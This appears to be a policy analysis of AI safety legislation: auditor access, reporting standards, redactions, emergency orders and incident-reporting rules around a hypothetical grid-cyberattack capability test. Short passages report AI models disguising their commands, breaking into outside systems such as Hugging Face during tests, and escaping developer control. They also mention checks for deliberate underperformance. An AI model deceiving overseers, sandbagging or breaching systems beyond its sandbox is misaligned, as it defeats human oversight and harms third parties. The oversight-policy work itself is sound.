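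The money would help the centre, whose budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Running the cyberattack plan once for five developers would cost about $8.2 million, or $11 million if all their safeguards needed testing too. Before giving the centre a larger role, Congress should give its director a fixed term, require the centre to log contacts with the White House about individual models, and make it publish every result or explain to Congress why it can't.

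### When employees talk to auditors

Even an independent auditor depends on people inside the company, who know which results looked odd and which tests managers cut short. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both the company's account and the researchers'. OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

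The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who shares its training methods without permission, even with a trusted evaluator. But whichever side is right, the dispute could make other employees more careful about what they tell METR. An auditor might not notice, because interview notes wouldn't show what staff had held back.

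A law can reduce the ambiguity by specifying in advance what employees may tell auditors. For the cyberattack clause, it could allow any employee to answer the auditor's questions about the model's hacking ability, its tests and its safeguards, in private and without a manager's approval. The company could require a secure channel for the most sensitive details, such as training methods, but couldn't use that requirement to block an answer. If it dismissed an employee within a year of their speaking to the auditor, it would have to give its reasons to the regulator, which could ask the auditor what the employee had said.

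## What must be recorded and published

Suppose that in the auditor's test for the cyberattack clause, the model solves 24 of the 300 tasks, two below the limit. The developer can announce that result in one sentence. A regulator needs a few pages to decide whether to believe it, and a second team needs thousands of files to repeat the test. A law that requires only "a report" lets the developer choose which of these to produce.

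### Four documents and their readers

| Document | Author | Main readers | What they need from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Developer | Compliance auditors, regulators | Promises specific enough to break |
| Pre-release report | Developer | Customers, journalists, researchers | Test results, and the reasons for releasing the model |
| Auditor's report | Auditor | Regulator, board; the public in redacted form | Whether the developer's claims hold up |
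| Evidence file | Both | The next auditor, accident investigators | Everything needed to check or repeat the test |

The evidence file is the easiest record to neglect because nobody reads it until something goes wrong. It should hold transcripts, test settings and scoring software, along with the records and interview notes behind any finding about the company.

Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, a developer keeps detailed descriptions of its evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives requires very large developers and their IVOs to keep the materials behind each assessment for five years. For a compliance audit, the developer has to keep only the report, but for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. That longer period would suit the evidence too, because if criminals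 use a 2027 model to attack a grid in 2033, investigators will want the original transcripts.

Records of the test plan's 15,000 attempts, at 20 million tokens each and about four bytes per token, would take up 1.2 terabytes. That fits on one ordinary hard drive, so cost is a poor reason to delete them.

### What the rules require in each report

The table compares the Code's Model Report, California's transparency report and the two outside reports in the July FRONTIER Act. The California column lists the duties of large developers, based on the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI legislation. Trahan's revision may change the last two columns.

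| | Code: Model Report | SB 53: transparency report | FRONTIER: compliance audit | FRONTIER: IVO report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and period | Model versions covered | Release date, intended uses | Not listed | Both |
| Materials and methods | How testers ran and scored each test, with sample transcripts | Summary of risk assessments | Methods and kind of information reviewed | Materials and methods |
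| Limits on access | Access and resources each test team had | How far outsiders took part | Not listed | Any limit on the IVO's work |
| Problems found | Risk estimates, limits of safeguards | Summary of results | Material deviations from the framework | Failures, deficiencies, material weaknesses |
| Corrective actions | Safeguards in place and planned | Other steps taken under the framework | Recommendations | Fixes needed for acceptable mitigation |
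| Signature | Not listed | Not listed | Lead auditor certifies the results | Lead partner certifies accuracy, competence, independence and compliance |

California requires the least. A large developer could argue that four sentences meet the requirements for the risk section: "We assessed cyber risk under our framework. The model stayed below our threshold. One outside evaluator took part. We took no further steps." Developers usually publish much more, but a regulator would have little legal basis to act against one that doesn't.

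The Code covers the tests in the most detail. A signatory must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a software bug spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would include a spoiled one only 41% of the time, while 30 samples would include one 96% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any test used to decide whether to release a model.

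The IVO must send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the findings before the Under Secretary sees them. The lead partner must also certify that the report omits no material information, which is a little too ambitious because an auditor whom the developer deceived can't know what is missing. It would be fairer to have the partner certify that the report includes all the material information the IVO knows.

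### The minimum for checking a result

None of the three texts lists the technical details that another tester would need. For the 24 solved tasks, the minimum is:

- the exact version of the model;
- which safeguards were on;
- the prompts and tools;
- the number of attempts at each task;
- the token and time budget for each attempt;
- the definition of success, and who or what did the scoring;
- the margin of error;
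- every departure from the plan, such as tasks the testers dropped or repeated.

Leaving out one of these details can make the score almost meaningless. If the testers made only five attempts at each task and the report omits this, readers won't know that the same model might solve anywhere from 24 to about 170 tasks with the full 50 attempts.

A reporting standard gives developers a fixed list of such details. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to write one, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover most of the list above. They also cover a sample question, a comparison with human experts, which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how long the company had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them. McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly easy to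 extend to hacking. A hacking version would need more detail on budgets and tools.

STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests, so a bad test with a thorough write-up would score highly. It also covers little about the auditor. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fills that gap with a template covering six subjects: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each subject, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A drafter could require STREAM's criteria for reporting the tests and an audit card for reporting the circumstances of the audit.

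### How complete published reports are

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19.

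Seven of the criteria went unmet in every report. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's ability, or concrete conditions that would prove the conclusions wrong. The Code now requires something close to the last of these, but in a document for the AI Office.

The sample is small, and all three researchers had helped write the standard, which came out after the reports. But they picked companies already among the most open, so a wider sample would probably have scored worse.

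A missing detail can make a comparison between models misleading. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format but not how it might affect the comparison.

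Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 and scored each from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on nine subjects. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and scope (1.25), and lowest for the auditor's access and resources (0.35) and how the auditor was chosen and paid (0.15).

Outside evaluators disclosed only slightly more than developers. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes averaged just under 1, compared with 0.8 for the developers' 13 reports. All seven scored zero on selection and payment. The public relies on these organisations for independence, and they could disclose who paid them in one sentence.

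*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent study, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation available. These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, not only safety tests, and a setting missing from the study's database may still appear in the original report.

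Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. A score that nobody has repeated therefore deserves some suspicion, even if the developer is honest. The July FRONTIER Act would help a little by requiring machine-readable summaries in transparency reports, making such comparisons much easier.

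### What a developer may black out

Some details should stay secret. A full report on the cyberattack test would contain 300 tasks that the auditor wants to reuse and working attacks on equipment that its makers haven't yet fixed. SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The July FRONTIER Act also allows redactions to protect the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". This exception is very broad, since nearly everything in a chapter on safeguards describes such a mechanism.

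California and the FRONTIER Act both require the developer to describe and justify each redaction and to keep the removed text for five years. California doesn't require the developer to send that text to anyone. The FRONTIER Act does, but its clauses on compliance audits conflict. One requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions, while another gives the Under Secretary only a redacted audit report on request. Congress should delete the second clause.

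The Under Secretary can review a redaction in an IVO report within 30 days if a federal or state attorney general considers it too broad. Researchers and journalists can't request this review, and the bill exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests. In Europe, the AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public gets a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

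STREAM offers a partial solution for sensitive details. The developer shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement in its report. Readers still can't check the details themselves, but they know that someone other than the developer has seen them.

The summary can mislead even when every redaction is proper. Suppose an auditor tested only the finished product, with filters on, and complained about that limit. The developer could truthfully write, "Independent experts tested our model and found that it solved 8% of hard hacking tasks," and leave out the filters and the complaint. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer writes the public summary of both the compliance audit and the IVO's assessment. The auditor should write it instead. The law should also list facts that nobody may redact: the score, the pass rule, the safeguards in use, the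 number of attempts, the limits on access and any departures from the plan.

### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large developers from misdescribing how they follow their own frameworks. Large developers that break the law face a fine of up to $1 million, which only California's attorney general can seek. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk from its frontier model also breaks the law, but faces no fine under it.

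The July FRONTIER Act has the same maximum penalty, but it covers developers of every size and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If a court applied that rule to a false report that stayed online for 90 days, the penalty could reach $90 million. But the government would have to prove that the developer knew the statement was inaccurate or gave a false impression, which is harder than proving that it was misleading. Both texts excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith.

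The bill's ban on false statements by developers is also limited to the transparency report and, for very large developers, the report they send the government after an IVO's assessment. It doesn't mention the public summaries of audits, which most readers will see first. An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent or omit anything material, and could lose its licence for doing so.

### A one-page record for the cyberattack clause

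The record below is for an imaginary model that passed. It would appear at the front of the auditor's report, and each line would refer to the evidence file.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the model find usable flaws in grid control equipment often enough to cross the 19% threshold? |
| Model | Model A, build 7, without filters or refusal training; fingerprint on file |
| Auditor | Assigned by the regulator and paid from the common fund; no conflicts |
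| Dates | 1 March to 23 April 2027 |
| Access | Everything the clause lists; no grounds to request fine-tuning or activations |
| Prompts and tools | Frozen on 2 April, before the real tasks began |
| Attempts and budget | 50 per task, up to 20 million tokens each |
| Scoring | A task counts as solved if any attempt finds a usable flaw; people checked every success |
| Pass rule | 26 tasks or fewer, fixed before testing |
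| Result | 24 of 300 (8%); true rate below about 11% with 95% confidence |
| Failed attempts | People read 300; bugs or refusals caused 9 (3%), within the 5% limit |
| Deliberate underperformance | Method caught 8 of 10 planted copies; no sign in this model |
| People using the model | Solved 2 of 30 tasks it had failed; combined rate about 14% |
| Red team | No material help with other stages of the attack |
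| Repeat by second auditor | 30 tasks, same outcome on 29 |
| Departures from plan | Server fault spoiled 212 attempts; testers repeated them |
| Not tested | Other kinds of attacker, unprompted attacks by the model, safeguards in the finished product |
| Decision | Passes until 23 October 2027, unless a change to the model requires an earlier test |
| Signed | Lead auditor and head of testing |

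The developer could publish this page without redactions, because it describes no tasks, flaws or training methods. The developer would probably most want to leave out the line on what nobody tested.

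## From test result to decision, and when to test again

Model A, the imaginary model in the record above, passed. Suppose a second one, Model B, solves 40 of the 300 tasks, over the limit of 26. Sixty teams then attack the safeguards on the finished product, and 20 of them get useful help, more than the 12 the rule allows. Under the cyberattack clause, the developer may not release Model B, but most of the rules now in force give nobody the power to enforce that.

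### Who could stop Model B

| Regime | Who can stop a model | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A restriction or recall must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| California and New York | Nobody | |
| Current federal practice | Nobody | |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | It withholds approval |
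| SAFE AI Act draft | Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court | The Commerce Department persuades the court |

The mildest consequence is publication. In California, the developer would summarise the result in its transparency report and could release Model B the same day. If the release broke the company's own framework, the company would risk only a fine. SB 1047, a stronger California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

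In Europe, the developer sends its Model Report to the AI Office but doesn't have to wait for permission. The Commission can then require fixes, restrict the model or order a recall. A company that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion of revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. The Commission has had these powers for only four months.

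The US government's own pre-release reviews are voluntary, including those under the June executive order that Roll Call (2026) describes. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act, which Senator Schiff announced on 3 December, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The Act would also give that approach legal force. The order gives reviewers no veto, though a developer that released Model B against their advice might lose the government's goodwill.

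Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft Senate bill that combined a similar power to block models with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

Anthropic's position seems to have shifted during 2026. In June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the company proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed. The draft it circulated in October leaves the decision to a court, which must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim cites, points out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. A judge would therefore have to weigh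 Model B's lost customers but not the blackouts. Adding a sentence that requires the court to consider both kinds of harm would fix this.

### From a list of fixes to an emergency order

Under the July FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that receives a bad assessment has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended fixes. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the developer reports to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

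The bill requires the developer to describe its response, but leaves regulations to specify when a fix is mandatory. Without such a regulation, the developer of Model B could answer that it planned to do nothing. The IVO would call this inadequate, but the model could stay on sale.

The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk, which the IVO must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use in stages:

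1. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at the time.

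Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order also covers fine-tuned versions and, normally, later models trained largely on the banned model's output, so a developer couldn't escape it through distillation.

An order can be narrow, which is probably the bill's best feature here. For Model B, the Secretary could limit sales to vetted customers until no more than 12 of 60 teams get past the safeguards. Defenders could keep using the model to find flaws while the company improved its filters.

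But the July bill offers few options between an exchange of letters and an emergency order. Model B may well warrant compulsory repairs without being an emergency. Congress could let the Under Secretary make an IVO's recommended fix binding, with a right of appeal, and reserve emergency orders for developers that refuse or dangers that can't wait.

An order to stop also works only if the company can stop. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says no law now guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a malfunctioning system. A kill switch would not stop copies of a model that other people run on their own machines from published weights.

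### When the evaluator hasn't finished

Any pre-release test needs a rule for what happens if it runs late, and OpenAI proposed one in its June blueprint for federal law. The federal testing centre would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block it, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. An overstretched centre would then let models through untested, which is why the Institute for Security and Technology stresses the centre's capacity.

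Testing every release in full would be hard. Since Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic has introduced at least eight more models, or about one every five weeks. The test plan for the cyberattack clause takes eight or nine weeks, four or five of them after training ends. If every model needed the full plan, testers would nearly always be working on one or two from Anthropic alone.

Even if five developers each submitted only four models a year, the tests would take 160 team-weeks. Three teams working without a break can supply 156. Four teams would be enough on average, but if the models arrived at random times, about half would have to wait for a free team. With five teams, about a quarter would have to wait.

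If the developer may ship the model once the testing deadline passes, it gains from any delay in testing. The developer could take two weeks to provide the version without safeguards, then another week to answer questions about the logs. If the developer must instead wait until testing is finished, an understaffed agency could hold up a good product for months without finding anything wrong with it.

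American merger law has a useful compromise. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days, then may go ahead if officials haven't acted. If officials ask for more information, the waiting period pauses until the companies provide it.

The cyberattack clause could work much the same way. The evaluator would get 45 business days from the day the developer has supplied everything on the access list. If the evaluator hadn't finished by then, the developer could release the model to vetted customers, and to everyone 30 days later unless the regulator gave written reasons for an extension. Open models should get no automatic release, because a bad result that arrived a week after release would be useless.

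The SAFE AI Act draft has a different timing problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would give the Secretary emergency powers almost immediately. Most of the other measures would take 18 months, and until then the Secretary could stop a model but might not have the tests needed to decide whether to stop it.

### A failed test is weak proof of danger

The developer of Model B has an awkward but reasonable defence. Its model found flaws in 13% of the tasks, below the 19% capability threshold. By the earlier formula, a model at 13% would add about $1.2 billion a year in expected damage even without safeguards, less than the $2 billion the legislature was willing to tolerate.

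The clause still rejects Model B because it leaves a margin for better tools over the next six months and makes the developer prove that the model is safe enough. If a regulator had to prove that the model was too dangerous, the same result would favor accepting it.

| Tasks solved out of 300 | What the score shows with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 26 or fewer | The true rate is below 12%, so the developer has proved its case |
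| 27 to 68 | Neither side has proved its case |
| 69 or more | The true rate is above 19%, so the regulator has proved its case |

For every score in the middle row, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. If a drafter chooses a pass mark and then requires the government to prove danger, the limit in effect rises from 26 tasks to 68.

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to show at the hearing that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase. In federal contracting rules, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not." If the same meaning applied here, a score somewhat below 69 could be enough, at least to show that the model has the ability.

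The bill also requires the Secretary to do a technical assessment before making a final finding, but only if the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, which the assessment must then apply. A department that has published no methods can skip the assessment, so the bill should require it to publish them within a fixed time.

### How soon is "imminent"?

Even a score of 69 would show only what the model can do. To issue an order, the Secretary must also find that the catastrophic risk is imminent.

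For a model exactly at the 19% threshold, the earlier assumptions imply about 1.4 successful attacks on power grids a year, compared with 0.36 without the model. The chance of at least one success during a 45-day provisional order is then about 16%, up from 4%. This is a large increase in a terrible risk, but in everyday speech, few people would call a blackout imminent if it had a 16% chance of happening in the next six weeks.

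The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of great harm, so the risk can be present today even if the harm is a year away. On this reading, the Secretary could act against the model at the threshold. The developer's lawyers would reply that "imminent" must add something, or Congress would have left it out. Since 2024, American courts have decided such questions themselves instead of deferring to the agency, so the answer would be uncertain until a judge ruled.

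The SAFE AI Act's sponsors may be heading for a stricter test. In a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". A statute could avoid arguments over what that phrase covers by giving numbers, such as a model that adds at least ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe within a year. The estimate would be rough, but both sides would be arguing about the same quantity.

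### The case against a low bar

If officials could block models on weak evidence, they would often block safe ones. Suppose that one in 20 new models is dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In a year with 20 new models, the test would on average flag 0.8 dangerous models and 0.95 safe ones. More than half of the blocked models would be safe, and some would be tools that defenders needed.

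A low bar is also tempting to misuse. An administration that disliked a company could find some worrying test result for nearly any capable model, and a six-week suspension during a product launch could do the company lasting damage.

The first objection is weaker than it looks because a flagged model in this example still has a 46% chance of being dangerous. With the costs assumed earlier, blocking makes sense whenever that chance is above about 9%. A rule that blocked only models more likely than not to be dangerous would allow this one to be released.

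The worry about misuse is more serious, but the better answer is to limit what officials can do on weak evidence. A short, narrow order could require only reasonable suspicion, while a longer or broader one should require more. The July FRONTIER Act roughly follows this pattern. It also prevents the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts, requires notice to Congress within three days, and bars the president from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

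However, except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary makes it final. Allowing a judge to hear an urgent challenge within a week, while the order stays in force, would be a useful protection with little loss of safety.

### How long a pass should last

Model A solved 24 tasks, or 8%, and its pass lasts six months. If better tools keep raising scores by half every six months, the model would reach the 19% threshold after about 13 months. If its true score is 11%, the top of the margin of error, it would get there in about eight months, so a six-month limit is cautious but not excessive.

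An open model needs a much larger margin because nobody can recall it. If tools improved at the same rate for three years, scores would rise more than elevenfold. To stay below 19% for those three years, an open model would need a true rate below about 1.7% on the day of release, and could solve at most one of the 300 tasks. Few capable models would pass, so a legislature that wants to allow open models would have to accept more risk or rely on better defences for the grid.

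A pass should also end early if its assumptions fail. Besides new tests after substantial modifications, the July FRONTIER Act sensibly requires an IVO to notify the government within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment after a serious incident. The developer's response to the IVO's report may take another three weeks to reach the Under Secretary. That delay is tolerable when tools are improving gradually, but too long when a way to defeat the safeguards is already online.

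The bill doesn't specify what the IVO should watch for. For the cyberattack clause, the evaluator could try the newest public tools on the 100 practice tasks every month, with ten attempts at each, for about $60,000. If the practice score had risen by half since the full test, the six-month allowance would be used up and the developer would need a new test.

The right interval also depends on how fast developers improve their models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in building new models. A regulator could use such disclosures to shorten the interval before it became dangerously long. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the federal testing centre require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities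 grow. If such a limit worked, a drafter could use it to calculate how long a passing result should remain valid instead of guessing.

### Incidents that the law didn't count

Real incidents can reveal what a test missed if reporting them is mandatory. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (TechBriefly, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum found that the state laws' definitions of an incident require actual harm, while the June federal draft's did not. The July bill also doesn't require actual harm for two of its four kinds of incident.

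| Kind of incident | California | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with the weights | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Yes | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | If it shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Same |

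This probably explains why the break-ins of 2026 created no clear duty to report in California. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, as far as is known, and cost far less than a billion dollars. New York's law was not yet in force. The last row is the closest match because some of the models disguised their commands. The benchmark was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But OpenAI could argue that a few minor attempts at disguise didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

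The public therefore depended largely on the companies' willingness to disclose. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies complained to the Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

The July bill would require a report within 72 hours, and a call to law enforcement within 24 hours if lives are at risk, but it doesn't define "loss of control". Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, and a company with that view could say its model had followed instructions on a badly configured network. Such arguments can last for years. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

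The 72-hour reporting period also starts only when the developer has enough information to believe an incident happened. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident, so even a prompt report would have come in August. A company that monitors its tests badly therefore gets more time to report. Outside testers have no duty to report, even when they run the exercise.

Other developers would learn little from the reports, because the Under Secretary would publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2028. American pilots' reports of near misses, by contrast, go into a public database with the names removed, so other pilots can read what went wrong. With a similar database, every laboratory might have learned in January that it should check whether its test environments were actually sealed.

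The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue for its losses whether or not anyone had filed a report, so this consequence depends less on how incidents are defined.

For the cyberattack clause, the reporting duty could require the developer, and anyone else running the model in a test, to report within 72 hours any case in which the model entered a computer or account without the owner's permission, even if it did no damage. The 72 hours would start when a reasonable check of the logs would have revealed the intrusion.
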